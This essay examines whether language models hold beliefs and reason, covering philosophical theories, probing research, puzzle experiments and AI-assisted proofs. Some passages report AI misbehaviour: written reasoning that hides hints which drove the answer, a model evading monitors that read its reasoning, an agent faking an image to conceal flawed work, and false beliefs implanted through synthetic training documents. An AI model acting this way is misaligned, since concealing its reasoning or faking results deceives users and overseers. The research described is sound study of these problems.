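When a model tells a nurse that a drug is safe in pregnancy, she may want to know whether the model believes it. This is a separate question from whether the model understands pharmacology. The answer depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers have three main theories.

### Dispositions, interpretation and representation

Suppose Ana believes that there is milk in the fridge. She goes to the fridge when she wants tea, says yes when a flatmate asks about milk, concludes that she needn't buy any, and would feel surprised to find none. According to dispositionalism, having the belief is being disposed to react in these ways. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, distinguish a narrow version, which counts only dispositions to act and think, from a wide one, which adds dispositions to have conscious experiences such as surprise.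 The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds the wide version, and considers something with only some of the usual dispositions a borderline believer.

Interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett defended, says that Ana has the belief if we can explain and predict her behaviour well by treating her as a rational agent who has it. What goes on in her head doesn't directly matter. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor say that having the belief means having an internal state that represents milk in the fridge and plays the right causal role, for example by combining with her desire for tea to send her to the kitchen. Fodor also thought such states must have parts that can recombine, so that anyone who can think that the milk is behind the juice can also think that the juice is behind the milk.

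A thermostat is a poor candidate for having beliefs on any of these theories. An interpretationist can apply the test that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report Dennett using for thermometers: ascribing beliefs has to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Saying that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer predicts its behaviour perfectly, but anyone who knows what a thermostat is for can already predict what it will do. A dispositionalist can add that it does only one thing in the cold, while Ana would also shut the window and look for a jumper. The metal strip in an old thermostat carries information about the temperature and turns on the heating, but it has no parts that could recombine into another thought.

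A chess program is a harder case. The easiest way to predict its next move is often to assume that it wants to win and has noticed that its queen is in danger. *Three Frameworks for AI Mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) notes that Dennett was famously liberal about attributing beliefs and desires in such cases. A narrow dispositionalist can be liberal too, since the program acts as something that wanted to save its queen would act. On Schwitzgebel's view, the program is a borderline case at best, because presumably nothing ever surprises it. For a representationalist, the answer depends on how the program works. If it stores the position of every piece and consults this record to choose a move, it represents the board. But suppose it usually gives up a knight to save a bishop, although nothing inside it represents their relative value. An interpretationist may still say that it believes bishops are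 worth more, but a representationalist will deny this.

A chatbot that names Paris as the capital of France will also plan a train journey to the French capital and correct someone who says it is Lyon. It is therefore easy to interpret as believing that Paris is the capital, and it has many of the dispositions of someone who believes this. If it has no experiences, it is a borderline case on Schwitzgebel's theory, however good its answers are. For a representationalist, whether it has the belief depends on whether something inside it represents this fact and helps to produce all these answers.

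Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the case for belief is stronger when software gives a language model a memory and goals. In Smallville, a simulated village from 2023, each character's observations, plans and goals were stored as sentences in a file that a language model used. One character began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their suggestions into the plan. It is hard to explain what those conversations had in common without supposing that the character wanted to hold a party.

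### Five conditions on representation

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models represent the world and then whether the models are disposed to act as believers do. They take five conditions for representation from competing philosophical theories and argue that language models meet all five.

To represent something, an internal state must carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire, and must affect what the system does. A network trained on Othello games meets both conditions, since probes can recover the board position from its activity and changing that activity changes its moves.

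Representations must also interact in ways that resemble everyday reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study by Musker and Pavlick about words such as "mop". In one story, Jane ties thick cloth to a stick to wipe up a spill, and John later uses the object on another spill. When the researchers varied such details, GPT-4's judgements about what to call the object changed much as people's do. How someone built and used the object mattered more than why they made it. The study examined only GPT-4's answers, and Musker and Pavlick did not conclude that it builds causal models.

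A fourth condition is that relations among the representations mirror relations among the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, a few examples pairing names of reds with the numbers computers use for colours. It could then pair names of blues with the right numbers, which suggests that it already represented how the colours relate to one another. The researchers also rotated the colour scale to check that it wasn't relying on memorised pairs.

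Finally, the states must have a function that comes from a selection process. Like Mollo and Millière, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can provide such functions, although its adjustments, unlike mutations, aren't random.

They concede that a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of these conditions, but say that language models meet them to a much higher degree. They also leave aside theories on which representation requires conscious experience. Within those limits, the case is strong and doesn't depend on any one theory being right.

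### Whether models act as believers do

Belief requires more than representation, since a map represents a town without believing anything about it. Beliefs also have to combine with desires to guide action, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have internal states that do this.

Some of their evidence comes from games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT made more generous proposals after playing the other role. Coding agents provide better evidence. When an agent traces a fault through several files, it is natural to say that the agent believes the fault is in one of them and intends to fix it.

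However, users set these agents' goals, and an agent that starts every session afresh doesn't build up a lasting set of beliefs, though this second point is weaker for systems that remember earlier conversations. Training may also have produced a patchwork of habits that different prompts trigger. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. A believer pursues the same goal in different ways as circumstances change, but a small change of wording can make a model behave very differently.

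Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to beat you at chess and another wants to write you a poem. An agent's beliefs would then disappear when its conversation ends. The second is that one aim, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation, and that what a model says doesn't always match what it believes. In that case, its statements are poor evidence of its beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest testing how consistently a model keeps to its strategy in a game when the prompt changes.

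Cappelen and Dever (2025) use the opposite method in *Going Whole Hog*. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, Cappelen and Dever argue directly from the fact that language models answer questions and make suggestions to the conclusion that the models have beliefs and desires. This step is natural because someone who answers a question normally knows the answer, and someone who knows it believes it. The method is also attractive because we are more certain that ChatGPT answers questions than of any theory of belief.

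The weak point in the argument that chatbots have beliefs because they answer questions is the word "answers". In some sense, a ticket machine answers a question about the fare, but nobody infers that it has beliefs. A defender can reply that a chatbot answers questions on almost any subject and handles follow-up questions. The defender then has to explain why that range of abilities is evidence of belief when the ticket machine's answer is not, which is the kind of thing a theory of belief is supposed to explain.

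### Four standards for a belief inside a model

A standard way to measure people's beliefs is to look at which bets they prefer. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows thinks rain is more likely. A language model can't collect the dollar, and might not care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning a way of marking sentences as true or false that the model uses to determine what it writes. They set four standards for such a representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a different degree.

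Accuracy means that, on subjects where the model ought to know the answers, most of the sentences it marks as true are true. Otherwise, its beliefs couldn't help explain why it does so well. But a probe can be accurate without detecting truth. Azaria and Mitchell built a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones, using examples without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing.

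Coherence means that the marks fit together. If they are probabilities, the probability of a claim and the probability of its negation should add up to 1. Suppose a probe gives 0.8 to "The museum opens on Mondays" and 0.35 to "The museum does not open on Mondays". These sum to 1.15. A person with those degrees of confidence might pay 80p for a ticket worth £1 if the museum opens on Mondays and 35p for one worth £1 if it doesn't. They would then lose 15p in either case. A sum of 1.01 would be a much smaller fault, and people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

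Coherence also requires the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Coherence isn't enough to identify beliefs, because everything that is true in a consistent fairy tale also fits together.

Uniformity means that the model represents truth in the same way whatever the subject. If it does, researchers can find the representation using facts about cities and then use it to read the model's beliefs about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include this standard partly because it is useful to researchers. A model that represented truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

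Use means that the representation guides what the model writes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shift the model's internal activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards its representation of falsehood and the model then answers "newspaper", the representation was probably guiding its answer. Testing for use in general is harder because the same belief can lead to different behaviour depending on the model's other goals.

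### How stable a model's beliefs are

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must also be stable over time. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures whether a belief survives alongside the other things a model accepts or hasn't ruled out, which is a related kind of stability. A model may give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

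For a statement *P* that the model believes, its graded stability is:

γ(*P*) = (number of statements *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) ÷ (total number of statements *x*)

Here *x* stands for any other statement in the test set that the model doesn't disbelieve, and Pr(*P* | *x*) is the probability of *P* given *x*. The threshold *t* is the lowest probability among the model's beliefs. If there are 200 statements *x* and *P* stays above the threshold given 176 of them, its stability is 176 ÷ 200 = 0.88.

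Dies and colleagues tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or early 2025. They used statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. A probe sorted the statements into those the model believed, those it disbelieved and those it neither believed nor disbelieved. Examples for the last group used invented names, such as the city of Norminsk. To estimate Pr(*P* | *x*), the researchers probed the model's activity on sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*".

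Typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability, so stability provides information that confidence alone does not. The researchers also calculated how much they would have to adjust the probabilities to make them coherent. In the museum example, subtracting 0.075 from each number would be enough. Almost none of the models' probabilities were exactly coherent, but the typical adjustment was only 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words.

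To test whether stability predicts behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model's judgement of each one three times. The model's confidence in the less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. This support is limited, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one. The measure also counted movement in either direction, so it included cases where a model became more confident. The exact scores depend on the choice of probe and method of estimation. High stability isn't always good, since a false belief that no evidence could shift would be very stable.

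### Implanting a false belief

Another way to study belief is to give a model a new one and observe the effects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims, mostly in the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. Some were plausible news stories, while others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods: putting a persuasive instruction in the prompt, directly editing the weights associated with a fact, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents in which the claim was true.

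One of the claims was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test how widely the model applied it, the researchers asked for things like code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models usually applied the claims when they had received them through the prompt or the documents, but direct edits mostly failed to make them do so.

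The researchers then challenged the beliefs, either by telling a model that it had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense, or by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the belief. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. In a test with another model, longer reasoning made little difference.

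Training instilled the absurd claims less firmly. A model trained to believe the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. An interpretationist would have to say that the model believes the law to explain the first response, and that it doesn't to explain the second. On Schwitzgebel's theory, such a model is a borderline believer.

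Internal measurements were also mixed. An ordinary truth probe classed most of the claims, except the most absurd, as true whether the model had received them through the prompt or the documents. So the prompted models passed this test and applied the claims widely, yet dropped them under pressure. Slocum and colleagues also built a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from truths in a smaller model, and it caught most of the falsehoods. Among those implanted through document training, it missed all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even when the probe caught a falsehood, the model didn't necessarily disbelieve it. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, and the probe may have detected that difference.

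In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one small model to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. They tested it on new claims, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. Their "belief rate" was the share of answers that relied on the claim without citing the prompt. On simple questions, it was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. These beliefs were less robust under pressure than beliefs from ordinary document training.

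A model could get a high belief rate just by going along with the claim and not mentioning where it came from. Sutradhar and Roger say behaviour alone can't rule this out, so they also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's internal activity. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false claim, but much less prominent in the trained model. This suggests the trained model wasn't internally representing the claim as false.

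### Role play and the question of who believes

One view is that language models play roles. Berger and Dung introduce it in *Mask or Mind?* with an experiment in which a GPT model said that the thought of public speaking made its heart race and its palms sweat, though it has neither. In the best-known version of the view, given by Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023, a chatbot's beliefs belong to a character, and we needn't ascribe them to the model that produces its lines. Similarly, we can say that Hamlet kills Polonius because he believes him to be Claudius, without supposing that the actor believes it.

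Shevlin objects that role play normally requires an actor who has beliefs. We can predict what a character will do because a writer or performer with a mind has worked out how such a person would behave. If a model has no beliefs at all, something else must explain why ascribing beliefs to it predicts its output so well. The model may stitch together patterns from human writing. Shevlin compares this to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story or picture after seeing only part of it, and the result makes sense although nobody planned it. The comparison suits early models, whose tone and personality changed unpredictably. It is less convincing for assistants that keep consistent aims, take in new information and work with other agents.

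According to the persona selection view, which Marks and colleagues set out in 2026, a model first learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and later training favours one of them, the helpful assistant. Researchers have found some evidence for this inside models, where certain directions in the models' activity control traits such as flattery. The view leaves open whether the model has any beliefs besides those of its characters.

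Berger and Dung borrow the term "quasi-belief" from the philosopher David Chalmers for a state that meets the interpretationist's standard, whether or not it is a real belief. Both sides can then agree that the assistant quasi-believes that Paris is the capital of France. It is hard to settle whether the assistant really believes this, because good role play looks like real belief and the predictions of role-play theories are often unclear.

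Anyone who says language models have beliefs has to say what the believer is. Suppose a user asks a model to play a flat-Earther in one conversation and a geography teacher in another. If the believer is the trained model, it either contradicts itself or is pretending in at least one conversation. If the believer is the persona, there is no contradiction, because the flat-Earther and the teacher are different believers. If each conversation is a separate believer, two conversations with the same geography teacher involve two believers who agree.

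The answer may depend on whether a claim was implanted through training or given in a prompt. Training on documents changes the weights, so the belief about cakes can show up in any conversation, and it makes sense to ascribe it to the model or its usual persona. A claim in a prompt lasts only as long as the conversation. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that having a belief requires being able to change it in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so by this standard the model itself may have no beliefs. But it can revise its answers within a conversation, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the representations active at that point could therefore count as beliefs.

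### Belief as a profile

Shevlin suggests that we may not need to decide which features are essential to belief, because human beliefs vary so much. People tend to hold political and religious beliefs deeply and tie them to their identity, but they easily form and drop beliefs about where they left their glasses. Patients with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, yet often cannot say who did it or why. The philosopher Andy Egan has proposed that such delusions lie somewhere between belief and imagination.

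Shevlin therefore proposes describing belief-like states by their positions on several continuous dimensions. These might include how far a state responds to evidence, how freely it is used in reasoning about other subjects and how much emotion it carries. The model uses the implanted belief about cakes freely in reasoning about ovens and budgets. That belief resists counterarguments and presumably carries no emotion. The same claim in a prompt is used just as freely but gives way more easily. A chess program's "belief" that its queen is in danger differs from both because it affects only the program's reasoning about chess.

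Realists about belief object that this only describes how closely a state resembles a belief, and a state can resemble a belief without being one, as a dolphin resembles a shark without being a fish. Fodor argued that we can predict people so well by their beliefs because beliefs are real, particular structures in the brain. On such a view, a system could behave just as if it had beliefs and have none. In Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory, for example, people acquire beliefs automatically and hold them more strongly over time, and language models probably don't have states like that.

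Shevlin replies that this depends on which kind of thing we are trying to understand. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different types of cell, which have opposite electrical responses. Someone studying vertebrate vision will treat the vertebrate type as essential, while someone studying vision in all animals will look for something more general. People and language models may similarly share a broader kind of state. Shevlin accepts that we might find nothing in common between them except that ascribing beliefs helps to predict both. A realist could then agree with every score in a model's profile and still deny that the model believes anything.

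## Whether language models reason

A language model can write down its steps, which ought to make its reasoning easier to check than its beliefs, but "reasoning" covers several things. Suppose a student hands in a solution to a geometry problem she has never seen before. Her teacher can ask whether the conclusion is right, whether each line follows from the lines above it, whether she reached the conclusion by working through those lines or copied it from a neighbour and filled them in afterwards, and whether she would have noticed a gap in the argument. These are four separate criteria for reasoning. Højer and colleagues defined reasoning as logical inference, which comes closest to asking whether each line follows.

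### The puzzle experiments of 2025

Exam questions are a poor test of whether a model can reach correct conclusions on new problems, because they may have been in its training data. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) noted that models did worse on the 2025 exam of an American mathematics contest than on the 2024 exam, while people did better. This was a possible sign that the models had seen the older questions in training. The researchers therefore switched to four puzzles that they could make harder one piece at a time.

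The best known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. The solver has to move a stack of disks, largest at the bottom, from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the *n* − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves, *M*(*n*), is therefore 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

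Shojaee and colleagues compared models that write out long reasoning before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer directly. They ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. The direct versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the written reasoning helped on medium ones, and both kinds of model solved none of the large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude solved five disks almost every time but began to fail at around eight. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the algorithm. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning did not generalise beyond a certain complexity, and many commentators took this to mean that the models did not reason at all.

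*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by Claude Opus, objected that the models had run into limits on answer length. The first draft assumed that a model had to repeat the whole list of moves at every step, which would have reached the limit at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that the models didn't do this. At about 10 tokens a move, eight disks need only 2,550 tokens, and a limit of 64,000 leaves room for twelve disks. The corrected version argued instead that models chose to cut their answers short, and quoted one that had stopped "to avoid making this too long".

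That explains some unfinished answers but not the wrong moves. In an appendix added in response to critics, Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first error with eight disks typically came around move 40. To rule out bad luck in sampling, they also had DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token, and it still failed at eight disks.

Small errors add up over a long answer. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.9999 will complete 10,000 tokens without a mistake only 37% of the time, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. But the same model would complete the 2,550 tokens for eight disks without a mistake about 77% of the time, so the models of 2025 must have made errors more often than once per 10,000 tokens.

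Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a teacher who asks students to solve an integral by hand already knows that software can solve it. Both points are fair, since the models could state the method but couldn't carry it out for long.

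Another objection was about River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents share a boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had originally included such cases and marked every answer to them wrong. They later dropped these cases and pointed out that models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

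Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still failed at Hanoi from about eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer wasn't the whole problem. But it reliably solved the river crossing for 100 pairs with a boat for four, which is easier than it sounds because one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time without separating anyone from their agent. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty.

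These results are for models now well over a year old. In 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system works out what to do in unfamiliar environments.

### Proofs that nobody had written before

An unsolved problem is a better test of reasoning than a puzzle, because no training text contains the answer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* lists the main results of 2026. In May an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and a month later it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of a function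 closely linked to the prime numbers lie on one line. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Some results are stronger evidence of reasoning than others. In July, Alpöge and Claude refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a problem almost 90 years old, with a single counterexample. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, thought this revealed very little, because machines are good at checking large numbers of polynomials. Checking examples could not prove the Riemann hypothesis, because it covers infinitely many zeros.

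It is less clear how much of the reasoning was Claude's. In a note quoted in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), Alpöge describes choosing two ideas to combine, finding the right setting for them and then watching Claude pull far ahead, so the system that proved the theorem was a mathematician and a model together. Claude had much less guidance when it translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, it proved about 30,300 smaller theorems in 11 days, but the main ideas were already in print.

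### Whether each step follows

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community certified the proof a day later, after running it through several independent checkers.

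Human referees rarely reach that level of certainty. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber*, twelve referees spent four years checking a 1998 proof about stacking spheres and were "99% sure" of it. So if reasoning means producing arguments whose steps are valid, Claude has helped produce one of the most thoroughly checked examples.

But the check covers only the validity of the finished proof. A model working with Lean can propose a step, have it rejected and try another, and the final file contains only the steps that passed. The proof's validity is therefore due to both the model and the checker. Without a checker, models in 2025 broke the rules of a children's puzzle even though the prompt included the instructions.

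Following valid steps is not enough for reasoning in any rich sense. Lean's kernel, the part of the Lean proof assistant that checks proofs, does this better than any person, but it doesn't find proofs. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can confirm that a company's accounts add up without knowing anything about the business.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model's written reasoning may be correct and still have little to do with how the model got its answer. For example, Claude's explanation of a sum described carrying the 1, but its internal circuits had added the numbers another way.

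The written steps sometimes matter. In the Apple experiments, models that wrote out their reasoning did better on medium-sized puzzles than versions that answered directly, even when both could use the same total amount of text. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake to see whether the answer changed. It often changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others.

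Another method is to plant a hint in the prompt. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. In another version, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

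Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

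The same team trained a model in settings that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

These rates show that written reasoning often omits something that affected the answer, but not that the rest of the text had no effect. A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, whereas a long calculation may be impossible without notes. The rates for hints may therefore make written reasoning look less reliable than it is on hard problems. This reason for trusting it weakens as models learn to do more without notes. In November 2026 OpenAI found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi expects this problem to get worse.

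A language model that uses a hint without mentioning it in its explanation may still have reasoned. People often don't know why they chose an answer, and a published proof rarely records how the mathematician found it. But the model's explanation is an unreliable record of how it reasoned.

### Knowing when an argument fails

The Apple researchers also looked at the solutions Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried while working on each puzzle. On easy puzzles it often found the right solution early but kept exploring wrong ones. On hard puzzles it tended to stick with an early wrong solution. In both cases it was bad at identifying which of its attempts had worked.

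The impossible River Crossing puzzles could have tested this directly. Six pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, so the correct answer is to say that the puzzle has no solution. Lawsen wrote that models had lost marks for recognising this, but did not report how often it happened.

More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round in which the tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the two leading models averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude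 Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also relied on their first attempts, whereas a researcher who suspects that her first draft is weak will usually try again. The models preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that they didn't see the flaws in their own work.

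This evidence comes from one organisation, whose staff set the standard. Judging a research article also takes taste as well as logic, so a model might spot an invalid inference and still have a poor sense of which finding matters. But *The Remote Labor Index*, a larger project that compares AI agents' work on 240 freelance jobs with a professional's, found a similar weakness. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that AI judges gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times as high as human judges did, though the AI judges ranked the models in the right order. In one architecture job, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a flawed 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to catch this, and AI agents do that badly, so poor tool use may be part of the problem.

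### What a proof settles and what a failure refutes

The proofs of 2026 partly settle whether models reason. It is no longer plausible that models only repeat conclusions from their training data. Anyone who uses "reasoning" to mean discovering valid arguments for new conclusions should accept that models do it in mathematics, at least with help from a checker and sometimes a mathematician.

The proofs are much weaker evidence about the other criteria. The Lean file doesn't record how Claude found the argument. Because Lean rejects every invalid step, Claude could succeed without being good at noticing its own mistakes. It is also uncertain how far the skill extends. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, where no program can check the seating plan.

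The opposite claim, that any odd failure proves a model doesn't reason, is weaker still. A failure refutes the claim that a model always reasons well. It refutes more than that only if reasoning would have prevented it, and failures often have other causes. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly said that a person who saw only the label would expect chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often gave the same answer, which he took as a sign that it had no grasp of other people's beliefs. When later researchers added to the prompt that anyone can see into a transparent bag, many of the errors disappeared. Apparently the model had missed that fact, and could reason about beliefs once it was supplied.

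In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, although the method is the same. Someone applying the method steadily would be unlikely to fail earlier on the larger puzzle. This is good evidence that the model didn't execute the procedure reliably, but it isn't evidence about whether a later model can find a proof.

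Current failures look different from earlier ones. Ethan Mollick writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing) that the gaps in Claude Fable 5.2 are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. Each is one writer's impression, but both fit Epoch's results.

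Models are therefore strongest where a problem has a definite answer and a program can check the steps. They are weaker at judging work that no program can check. A lawyer who wants a model to find the flaw in a contract argument needs this ability, which the Riemann proof didn't test. Models' written reasoning also doesn't fully show what produced their answers.

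## Whether graded answers can replace the original question

Someone who knows how well a model proves theorems, how often it catches its own mistakes and how closely its written steps match the way it got its answer may see no point in also asking whether it really reasons. Perhaps the same goes for understanding and belief. The claim that we can drop the original question without losing anything, which we can call the replacement thesis, has three premises:

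1. The everyday concept of understanding has no essence, so no single feature settles whether a system understands.
2. We can check each criterion for understanding separately, and often measure how far a system meets it.
3. Once we have checked them all, there is no further fact about whether the system understands.

If all three premises are true, graded answers contain everything we could have learned from a yes or no. Sloman held a similar view in 1985. Family resemblance and the long failure to find a definition support the first premise. The second is true of many criteria, such as handling new cases, but nobody can yet check a large model's circuits for a whole subject. The third doesn't follow from the other two. A doctor can check every symptom on a list and still be unsure whether the patient has the disease, because the disease is more than its symptoms.

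### Whether understanding has a hidden nature

People used the word "water" for thousands of years before anyone knew that water is H₂O. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that such words refer to the underlying nature of the things people apply them to, even if nobody has discovered it yet. Pinder (2018) explains in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* that, on this view, the content of a concept is the essence of whatever has the right causal and historical connection to our use of it. So a liquid with a different chemistry wouldn't be water, however closely it resembled water. If "understanding" works the same way, studying how people use the word can't show that understanding has no essence, because scientists might still find one.

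Sloman points out that there are many kinds of mind but only one physical world, which is a reason to doubt that researchers will find a single nature behind a word like "understand". Even researchers who all study humans may be looking at different parts of a very complicated system. Sloman's 2002 paper compares them to blind people who each describe an elephant from the part they can feel. There is a precedent in chemistry, where "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals.

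But different minds might still have something in common. Birds and aeroplanes have very different parts, but the same physics keeps both in the air. The evidence from inside models suggests that a shared nature would have to be fairly abstract, because one small network adds by turning numbers into angles, while Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough estimate with the last digit. One candidate is an internal structure that matches the subject and controls the answer, which a system could have to different degrees. Discovering a shared nature would refute the first premise, but we would still give graded answers, just as we still measure temperature on a scale now that we know heat is the motion of molecules.

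The threat to the replacement thesis is greater if the hidden nature of understanding is something only brains have. A model that met every other criterion would then only appear to understand, as fool's gold only appears to be gold. However, scientists have to look for that nature in samples of understanding, and people disagree about what counts as a sample. The common factor may well involve neurons if the samples are all human, but it may not if they include dogs and machines. Water didn't raise this problem because everyone agreed that the stuff in rivers counted.

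### Strawson's charge of changing the subject

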